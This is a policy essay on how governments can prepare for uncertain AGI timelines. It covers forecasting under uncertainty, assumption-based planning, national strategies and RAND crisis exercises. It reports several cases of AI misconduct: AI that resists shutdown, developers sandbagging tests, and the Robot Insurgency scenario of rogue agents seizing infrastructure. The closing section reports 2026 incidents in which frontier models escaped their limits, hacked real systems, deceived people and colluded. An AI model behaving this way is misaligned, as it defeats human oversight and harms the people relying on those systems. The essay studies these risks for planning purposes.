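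The same calculations show when a disagreement between forecasters matters. Suppose the ministry cannot choose between the middle and late forecasts. If starting early costs an extra $300 million, it should start in 2027 as long as it gives the middle forecast more than about 5 percent of the weight, so it can ignore most of the disagreement. If starting early costs an extra $1 billion, it should do so only if it gives the middle forecast at least 54 percent of the weight, so it has to judge which forecast is more likely to be right.

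The ministry can also shorten the lead time. Choosing a site, getting permits and arranging a power connection might take two years and $100 million, and construction and chips another two years and $900 million. If the ministry takes only these first steps in 2027 and 2028, it can decide in 2029 whether to build, with two more years of evidence, and still finish in 2031. If it cancels at that point, it loses $100 million instead of $1 billion.

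### Planning for the forecast to fail

These figures all come from a curve drawn through three guesses. In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011) advises defence planners to assume that their long-term forecasts will probably be wrong. He repeats a US military summary of what a strategist in London would have believed each decade. In 1900 the enemy was France. By 1910 France was an ally and the enemy was Germany. By 1920 Britain had beaten Germany and was in a naval race with its former allies, the United States and Japan.

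Danzig thinks it is harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Investors knew a war was possible and how terrible it would be, but not that it was about to start. People who have thought about AGI for years could be surprised in the same way.

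Danzig favors better forecasting and using several scenarios, but he points out that scenarios help to evaluate strategies and do not supply them. He recommends five strategies: making decisions faster while postponing some choices, making factories quicker to switch products, buying adaptable equipment, building more equipment for short-term use, and paying for competing designs.

Danzig's main example of slow decisions is the MRAP, an armoured vehicle that protects troops from roadside bombs. These bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq from summer 2005 to spring 2008. All the major types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for the vehicles until late 2007. One participant defended the delay by asking who had a crystal ball in 2003. Danzig agrees that nobody did, and concludes that the Pentagon needs a second, much faster buying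 process for emergencies nobody predicted.

A faster process might not have been enough, because somebody would still have had to overrule the leaders of the armed services. A National Defense University study that Danzig cites attributes the delay mainly to resistance within the services, whose leaders hoped that wars requiring such vehicles would be short.

The advice to postpone some choices suits the data centre well. The ministry can pour concrete in 2029 and choose the chips and AI models in 2031, when it will know much more about both. It should also be able to replace one developer's model with another's without rebuilding everything around it. Danzig similarly contrasts the F-22 fighter, which does one job extremely well, with the B-52 bomber, which is "essentially a flying box" and has carried weapons its designers could not have imagined.

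Danzig also suggests watching the target of an attack instead of listing every possible weapon. Detectors for known germs will miss a new one, but regular blood tests of police officers and firefighters could show that people are falling ill, whatever the germ. A ministry worried about AI-assisted attacks on its supply records could likewise send someone to count the fuel drums. If the count does not match the records, something is wrong, even if nobody has seen that method of attack before.

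These strategies have drawbacks. A specialised system usually does better in the conditions it was made for, and paying for competing designs means cancelling some of them, which auditors may call waste. The advice to build for short use also doesn't fit power lines or harbours. Danzig accepts the first two drawbacks in exchange for not having to predict correctly.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) draw on more recent surprises. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's foreign policy. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, possibly within this decade, and want security leaders to be ready to adapt whether or not they believe in rapid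 progress.

All three of their examples are crises that happened. To know how often planning for the worst is worth the money, we would also have to count the feared crises that never came and what governments spent on them. Their argument is still a good reason to make a plan for early AGI, since a plan costs little, but it is a weaker reason to buy everything in the plan.

### Assumption-based planning

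*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the RAND researchers developed for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. Planners start with an existing plan instead of a forecast, and identify the beliefs about the future that must be true for the plan to work. Suppose the ministry plans that, for the next ten years, an AI system will draft shipping orders and an officer will approve each one.

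1. **List the important assumptions.** An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, calls such assumptions load-bearing. One here is that the officer will have time to check every order.
2. **Find those that could fail.** The planners look for plausible events within the ten years that would break each assumption. For example, the enemy might get an AI system that finds and attacks a new route within an hour, while the officer needs three hours to check the orders.
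3. **Define signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption weakening. In this case it could be an exercise in which many orders are out of date before the officer approves them.
4. **Choose shaping actions.** These try to keep the assumption true. The ministry could buy software that cuts the officer's checking time to 20 minutes.
5. **Choose hedging actions.** These prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The ministry could write and practise rules under which the system reroutes small convoys without approval and an officer can stop it at any time.

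Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging with the example of someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is shaping, and asking a neighbour in advance to lend theirs is hedging.

The oil company Shell used a signpost when it was considering a very expensive platform for a gas field off Norway. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their gas and oil markets to 35 percent, and prices could collapse if relations improved and those countries dropped the limit. Shell's planners therefore watched for political reform in Moscow, and their list of possible reformers included Mikhail Gorbachev.

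Few organisations have the resources to take every shaping and hedging action at once. To decide which ones to consider now, Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be warning that an assumption is failing. An action can wait if the warning will come early enough to complete it. If there will be no warning, an action can wait only if it is quick enough to be useful after the assumption has failed. All other actions are candidates for starting now.

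Developers can keep new models to themselves, so the ministry should not count on much warning of AGI. The data centre is therefore a candidate for starting now, because it would take four years. Switching to another developer's model might take six weeks, so it could wait if the ministry has already tested that model and signed a contract.

The method's developers admit that there is little hard evidence it works. Dewar says the surprises it has prevented are difficult to count, and offers cases instead. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed an endless economic boom. This surprised the head of planning, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. The method is also less useful in calm periods, when fewer assumptions are likely to fail.

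### Robust decision making

Assumption-based planning usually examines one plan by discussion, whereas robust decision making uses a computer to test several plans in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends robust decision making for deep uncertainty, in which decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to results.

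One way to plan for an unknown date has four steps. Decision-makers first set out their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a model many times, with different assumptions each time. Next, they search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. Finally, the decision-makers compare the options and their costs, and often repeat the process with a better plan.

A water agency in southern California used the method to test its plan for the years to 2030. In nearly 120 of 200 futures, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the agency had expected. The analysts varied six uncertain factors, but high costs came only from a combination of three: less rain, less of that rain reaching the underground reservoirs, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. The agency also tested a version that kept the same early investments but added a check every five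 years, with corrections if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This reduced the number of expensive futures to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which left 25 expensive futures.

These counts are not probabilities, because nobody knew how likely each future was. The agency learned where its plan was weak and found that correcting the plan regularly removed most of the weakness. This let people who doubted climate change support the same plan as people who feared it.

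In another case, analysts asked whether a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money. The US Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had both concluded it would cost them money, but had assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. When the analysts varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from zero to 100 percent, the guarantee saved money over a very wide range of assumptions. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the same method to the mix of munitions the US military should buy, and found one strategy that performed well across a wide range of futures.

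A very small version for the data centre needs no computer.

| Plan | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2040 | Clear signs by 2029 that AGI is decades away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything from 2027 | Not ready | Ready | Ready | $1 billion spent |
| Do nothing until 2029, then decide | Not ready | Not ready | Ready | Nothing spent |
| Groundwork from 2027, then decide | Not ready | Ready | Ready | $100 million spent |

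The third plan does well in most of these futures, but the table omits a weakness. If the signs in 2029 are misleading and AGI arrives in 2032, the ministry will have cancelled the building it needed. Only the first plan would have prepared the ministry for that future.

No plan is ready by 2030, so the ministry has to look for another option. It could agree with an ally to rent part of an existing secure data centre at a few months' notice. Combined with the groundwork, this would give the ministry at least some protection in every column.

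A real analysis would also vary the costs, the building time and what the enemy does. Its conclusions would still depend on the futures and plans the analysts thought to include. If no enemy in their model tries to cut the power supply, a plan that relies on one power line will look robust.

### Sorting the measures

Sarma and colleagues divide preparations into robust and timeline-contingent measures. Robust measures are worth having whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an unexpected kind of AI. They include technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Timeline-contingent measures make sense only if AGI arrives within a certain period. Strict safety requirements in the near future are justified if it arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to workers is justified if it arrives late.

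Most of the ministry's list contains something of each.

| Measure | Why it takes time | Its value if AGI comes late | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise and testing | People need hiring and training | High, since officials already buy and regulate AI | Start in full |
| Faster procurement | Rules and habits change slowly | High, since it helps with any surprise | Start in full |
| Energy | Permits, power lines and power stations | High if others can use the power | Begin where demand is likely anyway |
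| Secure data centres | Site, power and construction | Moderate, because chips age quickly | Do the groundwork and choose chips late |
| Doctrine | Writing is quick but training units is slow | Low if it assumes abilities that AI still lacks | Draft it and try it in exercises |
| Labour policy | Laws and benefit systems | Moderate, since they help in any downturn | Build the systems and pay out when jobs go |

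People who disagree about when AGI will arrive all have reason to put government expertise first. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025) lists government awareness first because only a handful of American officials understood the situation at the time of publication. Someone who expects AGI in 2060, decades later than the group does, should also want officials who can tell whether a vendor's system works.

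Governments have less time than it seems to wait for evidence of economic effects before changing labour policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years to set aside money for unemployment insurance, expand retraining, and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, retraining might not help much, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

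Robust measures also work best at a steady pace. If a ministry hires 50 AI specialists after an alarming forecast and dismisses them after a reassuring one, it will have nobody to judge the next forecast and will have to pay for training again when it rehires.

Some policy groups call robust measures "no-regrets" actions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum in the US Capitol where members of Congress and others discussed which of these actions the government could take. The phrase slightly overstates the case, because even a good testing laboratory takes money and specialists away from other work. But a government cannot train a team of testers in the week it needs one, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* stresses that some tools have to exist before an emergency.

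### Is it worse to be late or early?

Many people who want governments to prepare now argue that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and a country may fall behind rivals that planned better. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared early will have spent money on testers, experts and monitoring some years too soon, but they will have been able to use them in the meantime.

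Critics answer that this comparison leaves out much of what is lost by preparing too early. Money spent on a distant danger can't be spent on present ones. Rules that legislators write before they understand a technology can do lasting harm, because large companies can afford to comply and small ones often can't. Badly designed limits could also discourage research or stop people from using AI to defend computer networks. Sarma and colleagues note that these losses are easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

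The argument can also justify almost any expense. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. A measure that lowers its probability by one in a million is then worth $1 billion. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk, so an official who wants $10 billion can simply claim a reduction of one in 100,000. Advocates for every other remote catastrophe could do the same, and the ministry can't pay them all.

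The data-centre calculation shows how to limit this. It counts only the loss that the measure would prevent and only the risk that comes from delaying the measure. A catastrophe that the data centre would not stop, however severe, is no reason to build it. The ministry should also ask whether a preparation could make things worse, for instance by convincing a rival that it is in a race.

This reasoning strongly supports preparing early through testing and expertise, which cost little and are useful anyway. Its support for strict rules is much weaker, because they do harm immediately and their benefit depends on dangerous systems arriving soon. A government could draft such rules early and bring them into force later, but only if its legislature can act quickly.

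Sarma and colleagues want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. That is sensible for work a government can finish in time, but they admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready if the earliest forecasts are right. For those cases, they advise starting at once with whatever is quickest.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would give forecasts a much smaller role. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, and that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to base policy on. They recommend improving society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb and recover from unforeseen shocks.

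They put many defences outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so filters at the receiving end may protect people better than restrictions on the model. They also oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think such controls are hard to enforce and leave a society that relies on them unprepared when they fail.

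For the supply officer, resilience would mean a second harbour, spare fuel at the forward depots, and staff who can still plan a convoy when the software is down. These measures help equally against an enemy's AI, a storm or a strike, so the ministry could justify them without any forecast of AGI.

Resilience works less well against harm that comes too fast or is too large to recover from. A country can learn from a wave of fraudulent emails and improve its filters, but it may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic. The disagreement about timelines matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence rests partly on their belief that change will be slow enough for people to adapt. Somebody who expects AI to speed up its own development will also want some limits on the most dangerous models.

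Resilience also takes time to build. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrows from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials do not know what form a threat will take or when it will come, but still have to build ways to detect it and practise their response beforehand. If the second harbour needs four years of dredging, the ministry faces the same choice between 2027 and 2029 as it did with the data centre.

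## Trying national strategies in exercises

A second harbour or a secure data centre would help the ministry in most futures, but its government also has to decide how to respond to a rival country that is trying to build AGI. It could try to build AGI first, threaten to sabotage the rival's project, make itself harder to hurt, or negotiate limits. Supporters of these strategies differ on when they expect AGI to arrive and which dangers worry them.

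### Five problems to check a strategy against

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND have listed five national security problems that AGI might cause. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) recommended the list to a US Senate subcommittee as a way to evaluate the next national defence strategy.

1. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
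2. It might shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it at different speeds. Mitre notes that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it.
3. It might guide people without expertise through the steps of making a weapon of mass destruction, although they would still have to build it.
4. It might act on its own, against its makers' intentions, and resist attempts to switch it off.
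5. The race to build it might cause a war before anyone has it, because governments act on what they believe about a rival's progress.

A strategy may solve one of these problems and worsen another. Building AGI first might protect a country from a rival's decisive weapon, but it would not stop a terrorist from using a stolen model, and the rival might attack because it feared losing the race.

### Racing to be first

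The case for racing rests mainly on the first two problems. If the first country with AGI gains a large and lasting advantage, coming second could be a disaster. SCSP, an American policy group, reported in its *AGI Memo* (January 2025) that China had at least two national programmes openly aimed at AGI, while the United States had no named national programme. This comparison worries supporters of racing.

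Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the speed of AGI development in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. Similar uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba early in the nuclear age. Faster development would shorten this period, provided governments could see enough of one another's test results and computing power. Kreps expects full AGI between 2040 and 2055.

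James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that the winner of the race would gain much. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities, and he thinks AGI is unlikely to change that. The invader would have to disable nearly all of those weapons on the first attempt, without having tested its plan under real conditions. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys and move its launchers unpredictably. Even if missile defences became perfect, the defender could still smuggle in a bomb, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon therefore considers the first two problems on Mitre and Predd's list too unlikely to justify an intense arms race, and would focus more on the third.

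This is less reassuring for a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker take territory from such a country, or take marginal territory from a nuclear power. If the ministry's country has no nuclear weapons, the ministry has to ask how far it can rely on a nuclear-armed ally.

Miles Brundage's objection is that companies in a race neglect safety. They sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks. Three leading companies say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. The winner might also lose its lead, because a rival could steal its model. Brundage cites RAND research which found that AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers.

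### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might secretly interfere with a model's training or physically damage a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers would do this anyway, because none of them would wait for a rival to become overwhelmingly strong. If every country knows this, the threat of sabotage should deter them all from making the attempt.

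The most thorough criticism is *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND's Michael Mazarr. He points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It is also not obvious when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A country that secretly finished first could use its superintelligence to block the attack.

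Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. In the Cold War, neither superpower could safely strike first, because the other could still have retaliated. Under the sabotage strategy, both sides have to stay ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made many of the same criticisms in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

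Deterrence of this kind also depends on several premises all being true. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines them one at a time. It gives the first a probability of about 70 percent, partly because Chinese officials may dismiss talk of decisive advantages as speculation. If the strategy needed three such premises, each 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three held would be about 34 percent.

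### Riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry hard to disrupt, instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. They also want the country to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces, which may improve quickly. An enemy that expects an attack to fail has less reason to try one.

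Mazarr proposes a similar plan centred on resilience, and adds a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also spend more on intelligence about foreign AI and keep investing in American AI so that the country does not fall far behind. His plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces sudden defeat.

Riding it out works worst against the fourth problem, AI that acts on its own. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They think people may never be able to reliably control a vastly superior intelligence. If people can't, stronger defences might only delay a disaster, and governments would have to stop anyone from building the system.

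### Negotiating limits

Brundage wants governments to agree on minimum safety and security standards, check that others follow them, and reward those that do. He thinks the United States and China share enough interests to begin, since neither wants the other to lose control of its AI or a terrorist group to steal it.

Inspectors would start by checking computer chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Inspectors could work out how a country had used most of its chips and look for the rest. Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 950,000. A training run that takes one month on all million chips would take at least 20 months on the remaining 50,000. The country could still cheat, but inspectors would have longer to discover it.

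Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so an inspection thorough enough to establish what a system is for would probably also expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading countries and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by running it on distinct hardware.

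Even a country that wants limits may race because it expects its rival to cheat. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats this as a problem in game theory. Suppose two countries get 3 points each if both accept limits and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

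Now suppose that each country that races also does 2 points of damage to both, because its AI may escape control or help terrorists. If the rival accepts limits, a country gets 3 points by doing the same and 2 by racing. If the rival races, it loses 2 points by accepting limits and 3 by racing. Each country now does better by accepting limits, whatever its rival does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers to a more elaborate model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. But leaders would have to believe that racing does this damage, and many do not.

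### When the assumed date is wrong

The table shows what an error in the forecast would do to each strategy.

| Strategy | Arrival its supporters expect | If AGI comes two years earlier | If AGI comes ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 2040 to 2055, for Kreps | Less time to test models and guard them from theft | The uncertain period lasts longer, and rivals can copy the leader |
| Threatening sabotage | A sudden breakthrough, in no particular year | The leader may finish before its rivals are ready to act | Ten more years in which a false alarm could start a war |
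| Riding it out | Any date, though Mueller expects the 2030s or later | Defences are unfinished | Defences need constant updating but also work against other attacks |
| Negotiating limits | End of 2027, for Brundage | Inspectors have no tested methods | There is time for a treaty, but better software makes small stocks of chips more dangerous |

Early arrival of general AI would harm the negotiators most. In 2025 Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also noted that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate and verify. If his forecast is right, the limits he wants will probably come too late unless governments move much faster than usual. A ten-year delay in the arrival of general AI would make those limits far more practical.

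Threatening sabotage is the most dangerous strategy if AGI comes later than expected. If the chance of a mistaken attack is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one over ten extra years is 18 percent. Riding it out works best when the forecast is wrong in either direction, because a country can use partly built defences if AGI comes early and will still want them if it comes late. But this comparison considers only timing, and it does not answer the objection about AI that nobody can control.

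A government can combine some of these strategies. For example, it could strengthen its defences while negotiating. But promising not to attack a rival's data centres would conflict with threatening to sabotage them.

### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND runs short exercises called Day After AGI, in which players advise the US president during an imagined AI crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

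Each exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play the senior officials on the National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis and they discuss what to recommend. They then get a second briefing, in which the crisis usually gets worse, and have to reconsider their recommendations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about the race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks the government for support.

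Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and some suggested giving the companies access to classified data. Players had trouble deciding whether to believe China's timetable or the company's claim, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. In terms of the points game, the two groups disagreed about how much racing harms everyone.

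The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise with a total of 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government principals and staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, are spreading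 worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

In the first turn, players could not settle on a response because they did not know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

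Players also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but did not know which ones to choose or whether the government could do it. In the second turn, they considered ways to attack the AI, from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two of the runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Players in all four runs wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis. A government that had spent years threatening China's data centres would probably find it harder to set up such a channel.

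The players had to imagine a crisis only 12 to 18 months away, with politics and technology little changed. This kept the discussion practical, but nobody could assume ten years of preparation. The results are therefore most useful as a list of what the government lacked in 2025.

Later exercises produced similar lists. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped create. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, but their top priority was better detection of outbreaks.

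*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for a wave of cyberattacks. Officials lost time debating whether this was a national crisis, and had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became freely available, so putting pressure on the first developer was no longer enough.

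Players in both the American and European exercises wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems independently. Their agreement is some evidence that governments lack this ability, since the scenarios and countries differed. But RAND helped design all the exercises and used much the same method each time, which weakens that evidence.

### Canada's five futures

A one-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, examined several possible futures. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held it. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part.

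The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which gave them 30 possible futures for 2030. They chose five:

- AI stalls at roughly its present level.
- AI becomes very advanced but falls short of AGI, and society is dangerously dependent on it.
- Two or more developers have superintelligence that they can control.
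- One developer has such a system.
- At least one superintelligence is outside human control.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They left out a future in which AI stays at the level of AGI, because they expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately. They included superintelligence under human control, even though they consider it highly unlikely, because some companies and governments are aiming for it.

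The workshop produced several recommendations for international cooperation, including arms control and limits on AI in important military decisions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that if the leading AI powers will not cooperate yet, other countries can draft agreements for them to join later. This advice is useful for a middle-sized country, but it partly reflects the choice of futures, since three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030, which Canada could not manage alone. A workshop with more futures in which AI improved slowly might have spent longer on training workers and buying software.

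### Running an exercise and reading the results

The ministry should start with a decision it may have to make, such as whether to let its AI system reroute convoys without an officer's approval. In the first briefing, players could learn that an enemy's AI is finding new routes within an hour. In the second, they could learn that the ministry's own system has been sending trucks to the wrong depot. Players who gave the system more freedom would then have to decide whether to withdraw it.

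Before play begins, each player should write down what they mean by AGI, when they expect it and what they would do. They should do this again at the end, so the ministry can see who changed their mind. Note-takers should record every question that nobody can answer. It also helps to finish by asking what the ministry should have done a year earlier, as RAND does in some of its exercises.

To learn how the assumed date affects advice, the ministry could tell half the groups that AGI is six months away and the other half that it is five years away. It should assign players to groups at random and keep everything else the same. In *Two Moonshots*, players brought their own definitions, so those who already favoured aggressive policies may have been more likely to define AGI as a decisive weapon.

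The ministry should then count groups instead of players, because one persuasive general can sway everyone in the room. The 50 people who played *Robot Insurgency* formed only four groups. Even if just 47 percent of all such groups would recommend an action, all four would recommend it about 5 percent of the time. RAND also changed the exercise slightly between runs, so the four runs were not exact repetitions.

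Gaps that players discover are usually better evidence than the choices they make. If nobody in the room knows who can shut down the port's cranes, the ministry has found a problem worth checking, however unlikely the scenario. Somebody outside the room may know, but then the ministry should make sure the right people can reach that person in an emergency.

An exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is, because the designers choose what happens. Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control because the harm could be so large, not because they had found it likely. An exercise also covers only one future at a time, whereas robust decision making can test a plan against thousands.

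These exercises also cannot show whether a strategy would deter a rival. The players in *Robot Insurgency* all advised the American president, and nobody played China's leaders. The ministry could have a second team play the rival, but its officers would still have to guess how foreign leaders think.

Finally, players do not face the consequences of their choices. A player who recommends using an electromagnetic weapon does not cut off anyone's power, and can change their mind when the two hours are over. In a real crisis, the same person might be much more cautious, or might be tired and afraid enough to take a risk they had rejected in the game.

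## Choosing warning signs and deciding what they trigger

A ministry needs to decide in advance what to watch, because no facilitator will announce the start of a real crisis as one does in an exercise. An indicator is something officials can observe and track, such as how well AI systems do in port exercises. A trigger is a level of the indicator that starts an agreed review or action.

### What makes an indicator useful

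The ministry only needs to track numbers about AI that could change a decision. The supply plan, for example, assumes that an officer has time to check shipping orders. The ministry can test this assumption by tracking the share of orders that are out of date before approval, but not by tracking a model's score on a law exam, however high.

Officials also need to see the indicator move while they can still respond. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between annual reviews.

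A good indicator is hard to manipulate. A developer that wants customers may train its model for a known test, and one that wants to avoid regulation may prefer a low score. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train for the test but does little to stop a developer from deliberately scoring low. The ministry should therefore use several measures with different weaknesses, since few developers could distort them all.

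Finally, each indicator needs a named official who collects the data and can call a meeting about it. Otherwise, a worrying result could sit in a training officer's files for months without the convoy planners knowing about it.

About 80 people discussed which warning signs to watch for at the Federation of American Scientists' Capitol forum in September 2025. Participants thought academic benchmarks were poorly suited to this and preferred signposts based on what a system can do, such as automating much of research and development, working alone for long periods, or contributing meaningfully to military decisions. They also wanted governments to look for increased bioweapons activity, which could show that AI was making such weapons easier to develop.

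These signposts are closer than exam scores to what a government cares about, but they are vague. Two officials could watch the same system and disagree about whether it contributed meaningfully to a military decision, so the ministry still has to turn each signpost into a test with a pass mark. Bioweapons activity is also a late sign, because it appears only after somebody has started trying to make a weapon.

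### RAND's five domains, brought up to date

Sarma and colleagues propose monitoring five domains and connect four of them to a dispute about AGI. The fifth, sensitive capabilities, concerns security directly. Their table describes early 2026 and is already partly out of date.

| Domain | What it helps to settle | Status in early 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Whether present methods are enough for AGI | Well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Above 90 percent on both |
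| AI research automation | Whether AI will speed up its own development | Large reported gains in productivity, with people directing research | Strong evidence of faster progress at one company, with people still supplying many main ideas |
| Economic use | How long it takes for a capability to affect the economy | Some workers more productive, no visible effect in national statistics | Effect on national productivity still disputed |
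| Compute investment | Whether larger models keep getting better | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Little that outsiders can confirm |
| Sensitive capabilities | Whether AI can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them | Limited ability to complete complex operations alone | Able to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish |

The row on novel reasoning has changed the most. In January, people who doubted present methods could cite ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as evidence, but they no longer can. They still have reason to doubt them, because models that solve these problems have trouble learning on the job. The ministry should replace the two tests with one that the best systems still fail, such as *Continual Learning Exam*, and expect to replace that one too, perhaps within a year.

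The last row of the table was out of date within months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which frontier models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. The models hacked without human help and deceived people, and some secretly worked together. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what instructions the testers had given, because a badly worded instruction can produce behaviour that looks like defiance. The answer matters for judging the models' intentions, but much less for judging their abilities, because a model that broke into a real system after misunderstanding its task was still able to break in.

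The incidents concern hacking and provide little evidence about biology, which Sarma and colleagues put in the same row. The ministry should track the two separately so that officials don't mistake a jump in one for a change in both.

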